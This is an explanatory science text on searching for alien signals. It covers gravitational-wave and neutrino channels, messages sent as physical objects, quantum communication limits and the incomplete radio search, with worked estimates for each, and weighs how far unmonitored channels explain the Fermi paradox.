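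Even waving an arm produces gravitational waves, but they are far too weak to detect. Jackson and Benford (2018), in *A Gravitational Wave Transmitter*, estimate the strain from a burst of energy E at a distance r as

h ≈ 4GE / (c⁴r),

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The factor G/c⁴ is about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ in standard units, which is why so much energy produces so little strain. To reach 10⁻²² from a distance of 1 pc, a sender would have to turn about 10²¹ kg entirely into gravitational waves, roughly the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.

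Jackson and Benford's transmitter uses two tiny black holes, one with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about a centimetre, the other a tenth as massive. The smaller one approaches at nearly the speed of light, circles the larger about ten times and flies out again, and the sender then turns it round and sends it back. Small changes to its path would encode at least a thousand bits per pass. At 1,000 light years the strain would be about a tenth of the smallest LIGO can measure. The waves would also have a frequency of about 3 GHz, millions of times too high for LIGO.

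Jackson and Benford put the power needed at 10¹⁴ times the Sun's output in one passage and 10¹⁶ times in another. They suggest drawing it from a third, spinning black hole inside a mirror, but admit that the mirror would have to be stronger than the matter in a neutron star.

### A beacon at the Galactic centre

*A Galactic centre gravitational-wave Messenger* (Abramowicz, Bejger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a gravitational-wave beacon made by placing an object with the mass of Jupiter in orbit around Sagittarius A*, the black hole of about four million solar masses at the centre of the Galaxy. Any astronomer in the Galaxy would know that place, so sender and receiver could settle on it without prior contact. The object would have to be a small black hole or something similarly dense, because tides would tear an ordinary planet apart.

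It would follow the innermost stable circular orbit, the closest circle in which an object can remain without spiralling in. If the big black hole does not spin, the waves have a frequency of 1.07 millihertz (mHz), about one cycle every 16 minutes. The strain is easy to estimate. An object of mass m orbiting at speed v produces a strain of about 4Gmv² / (c⁴r), and on this orbit v²/c² is about 1/6. For Jupiter's mass, Gm/c² is about 1.5 metres, and the distance to us is about 2.5 × 10²⁰ metres, so

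h ≈ 4 × 1.5 / (6 × 2.5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 4 × 10⁻²¹.

That is stronger than LIGO's limit, but LIGO cannot detect such slow waves. LISA, a planned set of three spacecraft linked by lasers, could. *Advanced drag-free concepts for future space-based interferometers* (2009) gives the noise target for an earlier LISA design as 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ per root hertz at 5 mHz. Below that, the noise rises as the inverse square of the frequency, so at 1.07 mHz it would be about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per root hertz. Noise averages down with the square root of the observing time, so after a year it would match a strain of about 4 × 10⁻²³, giving the beacon a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. Abramowicz and colleagues give a ratio of 280.

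The strongest sign of a sender would be a frequency that did not change. An orbiting body loses energy to gravitational waves, and one on this orbit would soon fall in unless something kept pushing it. Pairs of white dwarfs also give off nearly steady waves in LISA's range, so astronomers would have to use the signal's direction and strength to show that it came from Sagittarius A*.

Keeping the object in place would take 2 × 10³⁰ watts, about 5,000 times the Sun's output. Abramowicz and colleagues say a single star could supply this for a billion years, but only if most of a small star's mass, or about a third of the Sun's, turned into energy. Nuclear fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy. The Sun will radiate only about one five-hundredth of the required energy in its lifetime.

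LISA will therefore be able to test this proposal, though not yet. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still developing the mission's telescopes.

### Do gravitational waves carry further?

According to Hippke, one advantage of gravitational waves is that their strain is inversely proportional to distance, not to distance squared. This helps the receiver, because a detector ten times as sensitive can pick up the same signal from ten times as far away and so search a thousand times the volume.

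The strain of a gravitational wave falls in inverse proportion to distance, but this does not save the sender any energy because, as Vidal and colleagues point out, the wave's energy still spreads out with the square of the distance. To produce the same strain ten times further away, a sender has to move ten times the mass in the same way, which radiates a hundred times the power. Light requires the same increase in power. The electric field of a radio wave also falls in inverse proportion to distance, but receivers for unknown signals usually have to measure power instead.

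### What LIGO would see

The LIGO team announced its first detection of gravitational waves in February 2016, after Webb's second edition came out. We have therefore begun to monitor this channel, though only for very powerful sources. LIGO is sensitive from roughly ten to a few thousand hertz, and in that range it has detected merging black holes and neutron stars. Their signals rise in frequency and then stop, and scientists search for them using calculated templates. A message could have a quite different shape, such as a regular series of bursts.

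Accelerating spacecraft might also produce detectable gravitational waves. Sellers, Bobrick and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Intelligent Life in Gravitational Wave Signals Part I*, calculated that LIGO could detect a craft with the mass of Jupiter accelerating to about 30% of the speed of light from 10 to 100 kiloparsecs away, which covers most or all of the Galaxy. A craft with the mass of the Moon would have to be within 1 to 10 parsecs. LIGO could thus rule out some extreme feats of engineering, but it would miss any transmitter on a scale we could imagine building. Vidal and colleagues' discussion of neutrinos and gravitational waves mentions no search of IceCube or LIGO data for messages.

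### Sending the message as an object

A sender who can wait might do better to send inscribed matter, meaning a solid object with information written into it. Christopher Rose and Gregory Wright argued in 2004 that this can take far less energy than sending a beam, because nearly all of a beam misses the receiver while an object arrives whole.

Hippke assumes that a gram of material can store 10²³ bits. A kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light would carry 10²⁶ bits and have 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, which works out to about 2 × 10¹¹ bits per joule. Hippke gives the figure as roughly 10¹¹, ten billion times that of infrared light sent between 10-metre mirrors 1 pc apart. By his formula for light, the mirrors would have to be about 3 km across to match it. At 1,000 pc they would have to be 100 km across, because the beam keeps spreading while the package needs no extra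 energy to coast farther.

The assumed storage density, about two bits per atom in a gram of carbon, is very optimistic. DNA stores about a fiftieth as much per gram, but it would still deliver far more bits per joule than the 10-metre mirrors. A 20-terabyte hard drive travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would deliver only about half a bit per joule, less than the mirrors. At 20 km a second it would deliver more than the mirrors, about a million bits per joule, but it would take some 50,000 years to travel 1 pc.

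Even at a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes 33 years, compared with just over three for light. But nobody has to be listening when the package arrives, and Vidal and colleagues note that it could wait millions of years for someone to find it. Learned and colleagues suggest that a short neutrino message might tell us where to look.

We have hardly begun to look for such objects. In the early 1980s Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched the points near the Earth and Moon where a probe could stay using little fuel, and found nothing. A package of a few kilograms could be almost anywhere in the Solar System without our knowing.

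An object can also signal without travelling to the receiver. A sender could put a screen thousands of kilometres across or more in orbit around a star, where it would block some of the light each time it passed in front. Hippke estimates that about a million stars would lie in the right direction for the screen to be visible from them, but each pass would convey only a few bits. Astronomers already record such dips in starlight when they look for planets, and a screen with an odd shape could show up in the same data.

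## Would an unmonitored channel explain the silence?

Alien messages could be passing us unnoticed on several of these channels. That alone does not explain the silence, because the senders would also need a reason to avoid the channels we do watch. A sender who wanted to attract newcomers would use a channel newcomers can receive, which is why Webb settled on electromagnetic waves.

### Senders who want to exclude us

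Perhaps some senders want privacy, and others want to exclude newcomers. Hippke (2021), in *Searching for interstellar quantum communications*, cites Subotowicz's 1979 suggestion that an advanced civilization might deliberately choose neutrino communication because its difficulty would limit contact to civilizations at the same level. Fermilab sent a message by neutrinos only 33 years after that suggestion. An interstellar neutrino link is still far beyond us, but technical difficulty may not keep newcomers out for long.

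In both cases, the silence is explained mostly by the civilization's motive, not its choice of channel. A civilization that wants to avoid us can still use radio if it points a narrow beam away from us. A civilization that uses neutrinos to talk to those it already knows, but would like to meet newcomers, can add a radio beacon.

The channel matters more in the special case where a sender wants to reach every advanced civilization, including those it has not found yet, without revealing itself to newcomers. It would have to broadcast widely, and a wide radio broadcast would reach us too. Encryption would hide the meaning but not the transmitter, so the sender would need a carrier that only advanced civilizations can receive.

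### The cost of filling the Galaxy

Hippke doubts that anyone could afford such a broadcast. In his comparison of information carriers, Hippke mentions a joke among astronomers that we only have to tune in to the right band to hear the gossip of the Galaxy. He replies that filling the Galaxy with messages would take a prohibitive amount of energy, whatever particle carried them, because every bit received needs a minimum energy of

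kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the background noise.

We can check how prohibitive this is. The faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, which gives a minimum of 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. A sphere with a radius of 10 kiloparsecs, a little more than our distance from the Galactic centre, has an area of 1.2 × 10⁴² square metres. Delivering one bit to every square metre of it therefore takes

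2.6 × 10⁻²³ × 1.2 × 10⁴² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ joules.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so sending a single bit would take all the energy we use in about 18 days, and a greeting of 1,000 bits would take nearly 50 years' worth. But a Sun-like star gives off enough energy to send about 12 million bits a second, so a civilization that captured only a millionth of its star's light could still send 12 bits a second to the whole sphere. Hippke's objection therefore applies to civilizations like ours but not to ones that run on the power of a star.

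The actual energy needed could be much higher. If a detector caught only one in a billion of the particles passing through it, the star's entire output would be enough to send only about one bit every 80 seconds. But a receiver larger than a square metre would need a weaker signal. For an unknown particle, we would also have to guess the background temperature.

Hippke also argues that an unknown particle would be worth using only if it were easier to focus or handle than light, faster, better at crossing space or able to carry more information. The axion, a very light particle that physicists have proposed but not found, would pass through dust freely. But light at many wavelengths loses less than 1% over a few parsecs, and anyone receiving axions would have to know the signal's frequency to within about a hertz. Hippke thinks it unlikely that any unknown particle would be more than a few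 times better than X-ray photons, unless our physics has fundamental gaps. He allows that someone might choose axions to exclude primitive civilizations, so the explanation again depends on the sender's motive.

### Quantum messages

Boyle (2024), in *On Interstellar Quantum Communication and the Fermi Paradox*, offers a better reason for senders to ignore us. They might have nothing against newcomers but know that we could not receive what they want to send.

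Quantum communication transmits qubits instead of ordinary bits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Writing out the joint state of N qubits can take 2^N numbers, which for N above 265 is more than the number of protons in the observable universe. A civilization that wanted to share the result of a complex quantum computation might therefore have no practical choice but to send the qubits themselves.

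An ordinary message can survive the loss of nearly all its photons, because the sender can repeat it. A quantum message is more fragile, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown state. If a receiver could recover the message from half the photons, a second receiver could recover it from the other half, and there would be two copies. So one-way quantum communication works only if the receiver catches more than half the photons. If a fraction ε is lost, the capacity of this kind of channel is 1 − 2ε qubits per photon sent, and it falls to zero once ε reaches one half.

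This requires enormous telescopes. A beam of wavelength λ is roughly λL/D wide after a distance L, so a receiving telescope of the same diameter D as the sender's catches most of it only if D² is at least about λL. Boyle's more careful calculation gives

D > 0.88 √(λL).

(The abstract gives 0.78 because it leaves out a square root.) The nearest star is Proxima Centauri, and the shortest wavelength that gets through our atmosphere is about 320 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. For that distance and wavelength, √(λL) is 113 km, so each telescope must be at least 100 km across. The largest optical telescope now under construction is about 40 metres across. At the hydrogen line, each dish would have to be more than 80,000 km wide.

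A telescope that large could also pick out objects about 100 km across at the receiving end. Senders near Proxima could see that we have no suitable receiver, so they would have no reason to send us anything. We would be unlikely to overhear their messages to others, because most of the light in each beam would enter the intended telescope. Boyle concludes that this is enough to explain the Fermi paradox if interstellar communication is quantum.

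An unmonitored channel would explain why we receive no quantum messages. But anyone with a 100-km telescope could also signal to us with an ordinary laser, using little power. From Proxima, a 10-kilowatt beam of visible light, widened to cover the whole Earth, would deliver about 200 million photons a second to every square metre. Sending an equally bright signal through a 10-metre mirror would take a laser of several hundred megawatts, well above the thresholds of Tellis and Marcy's search. To explain the silence, Boyle's senders would also have to have no interest in ordinary messages, or at least in sending them to us.

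The sender could also get round the size limit in two ways. The first is to keep an entangled partner of each photon (a particle whose state is linked to the photon's), wait for the receiver to report which photons arrived, and then use those pairs to transfer the quantum state. This works with much smaller telescopes, but the exchange with Proxima would add more than eight years, and the receiver would have to store the photons throughout. The second is to refocus the beam with a chain of relays. With 100-metre optics, the relays would have to be about a fifth of the Earth–Sun distance apart, so a link to Proxima would need more than a million. Boyle points out that many would be inside our Solar System, where we might detect them.

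Hippke considers a more modest use of quantum methods, sending ordinary information more efficiently, and estimates a gain of up to about a third in bits per photon. The receiver does not need to catch half the photons, so Boyle's size limit does not apply, and only one end of the link needs quantum equipment. If that end is the receiver and the sender uses an ordinary laser, we could detect the light with existing methods, even though we could not decode it.

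The sender might instead use light in which the number of photons per pulse varies less than in a laser beam. Hippke argues that astronomers could look for such light with commercially available equipment. Detecting it over interstellar distances would be hard, because nearly all the photons would be lost at random, making the number that arrive in each pulse look random too. Still, astronomers can already search for at least some quantum signals.

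### Would every civilization make the same choice?

Suppose signals from 1,000 civilizations are reaching us, and each civilization independently has a 1% chance of using a channel on which we would have noticed it. The chance of missing them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

If each civilization independently has a 99% chance of using only channels we don't monitor, the chance that we miss all of them is 90% for ten civilizations and 37% for 100. Unmonitored channels can easily explain silence from a few civilizations, but the paradox is most puzzling if there are many.

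The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. If the same physics leads every civilization to the same channel, a thousand of them could be as likely to go undetected as one. Hippke suggests that after another hundred or million years of progress, it may seem obvious to any civilization that all the others have settled on quantum communication.

An unmonitored channel is plausible for directed links between advanced societies, but for beacons the same physics favours light and radio. If physics does make one channel best, we have a good chance of identifying it and looking there.

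As Webb noted, small groups within a civilization might also send their own signals. *SETI in 2022* (2024) describes work by Lindsey, who questions treating an alien civilization as a "unified rational actor". Political scientists have already criticized the same assumption about human states. If each of 1,000 civilizations has several senders, we may have far more than 1,000 chances to detect a signal.

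### Missing visitors and waste heat

An unmonitored channel would not explain why aliens have not visited us. In 1975 Michael Hart argued from the absence of visitors that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that exploring the Galaxy's disc would take 50 million to a billion years, and add that a single expanding civilization would be enough to do this. In 1983 David Brin called the wider absence of any evidence of aliens the "Great Silence".

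Hart's argument assumes that visitors would have settled here permanently. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, point out that humans can now cross the Earth in days, yet most places on it show no obvious sign of us. The search for alien machines in the Solar System has hardly begun. Traces of a visit to Earth might not have lasted. Vidal and colleagues mention a study which found that artefacts from a population more than four million years old would be unlikely to survive.

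Waste heat is harder to avoid, because a civilization that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of the heat. Wright and colleagues describe a survey of 100,000 galaxies in which no civilization was using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. The survey would not have ruled out a civilization that used half the light, so the absence of waste heat is so far only weak evidence against large civilizations.

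These replies weaken Hart's argument, but they don't specifically support the wrong-channel answer. If incomplete searches can explain why we have found no probes, they might also explain why we have heard nothing by radio.

### The unfinished radio search

Wright and colleagues estimated how much of the radio search astronomers had completed by 2018. They defined the space to search as every combination of a signal's direction, distance, frequency, bandwidth, strength, polarization and repetition rate. They included transmitters within 10 kiloparsecs whose apparent power was at least that of the Arecibo planetary radar in Puerto Rico, as seen from within its beam. Signals could have any frequency from 10 MHz to 115 GHz and a bandwidth of up to 20 MHz, and could repeat as rarely as once a year.

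Together, the searches they counted covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. If the space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly the volume of a large hot tub.

One Breakthrough Listen search of 692 stars shows why the fraction is so small. It covered about 1/3,900 of the sky and 0.7% of the frequency range, and observed for 300 seconds, about a hundred-thousandth of a year. Multiplying these gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The search's limited sensitivity to distant and wideband signals reduces the fraction to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

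The result depends heavily on the bounds. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), Jill Tarter and co-workers earlier got results between 5 × 10⁻²⁶, if transmitters last 100 years, and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, if they last three billion years.

The fraction is also not the probability that we would have found a signal. If a transmitter near any of those 692 stars had been sending a continuous, narrowband signal at the frequencies searched, with about half the apparent power of Arecibo's radar, the search should have detected it. But it could have missed a network of one-megawatt transmitters broadcasting in all directions, even if they were 0.3 parsecs apart, which is closer together than the stars around us. Radio searches are therefore evidence against strong, steady beacons around the stars they have checked, but they provide little evidence about weak or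 intermittent ones.

Signals also have to be reaching the Earth while we are listening. If a new civilization started broadcasting in all directions every 10,000 years and each stopped after 1,000 years, there would be a million broadcasters over ten billion years, but on average only 0.1 of their signals would be crossing the Earth at any moment. If they started at random times, there would be a 90% chance that none is crossing now. *Signal coverage approach to the detection probability of hypothetical extraterrestrial emitters* (2017) makes the related, more general point that even if the chance of finding a signal is as high as 50%, the average number of detectable emitters is below one, however many there are in the Galaxy.

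A telescope can record a signal that nobody recognizes. In *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*, Haqq-Misra (2026) treats signs of technology that are within our reach but unrecognizable as a separate category, with its own search strategy. Some radio signals could belong in this category, because most searches look for narrowband signals whose frequency drifts steadily as the transmitter and receiver move. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) describes a search, using a South African array of 64 dishes, for signals that drift by up to 10 hertz per second in either direction. The search could miss an ordinary radio signal that drifted faster or irregularly.

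Searches have grown a great deal since 2018. In its first decade, Breakthrough Listen worked with ten major facilities at frequencies from about 0.1 to 24 GHz (MacMahon and Czech, *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, 2026). The MeerKAT search alone has made more than 1.2 million usable observations since mid-2022, each less than five minutes long. It adds about 29,000 new stars a month from a list of 32 million, and at that rate would take about 90 years to finish. Higher frequencies have had much less attention. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) set the first SETI limits near 250 GHz, using surveys made for other purposes.

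Some obvious places to look have also barely been searched. Observers in a narrow band of the sky could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun, and they might choose that moment to signal to us. They would then appear directly opposite the Sun in our sky. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, estimate that two large earlier radio surveys accidentally spent just 0.0004% of their time on that point. Their own three-night trial with the Allen Telescope Array in California found no signal.

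The full survey has now covered about 12% of its planned positions, and *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports 25 signals of interest from ten of them. The team plans to observe those ten positions again. Human interference is the most likely explanation, as it was for a signal that Breakthrough Listen detected from the direction of Proxima Centauri. That signal passed every test Breakthrough Listen used at the time, but researchers later found similar signals recorded while the telescope was pointing elsewhere.
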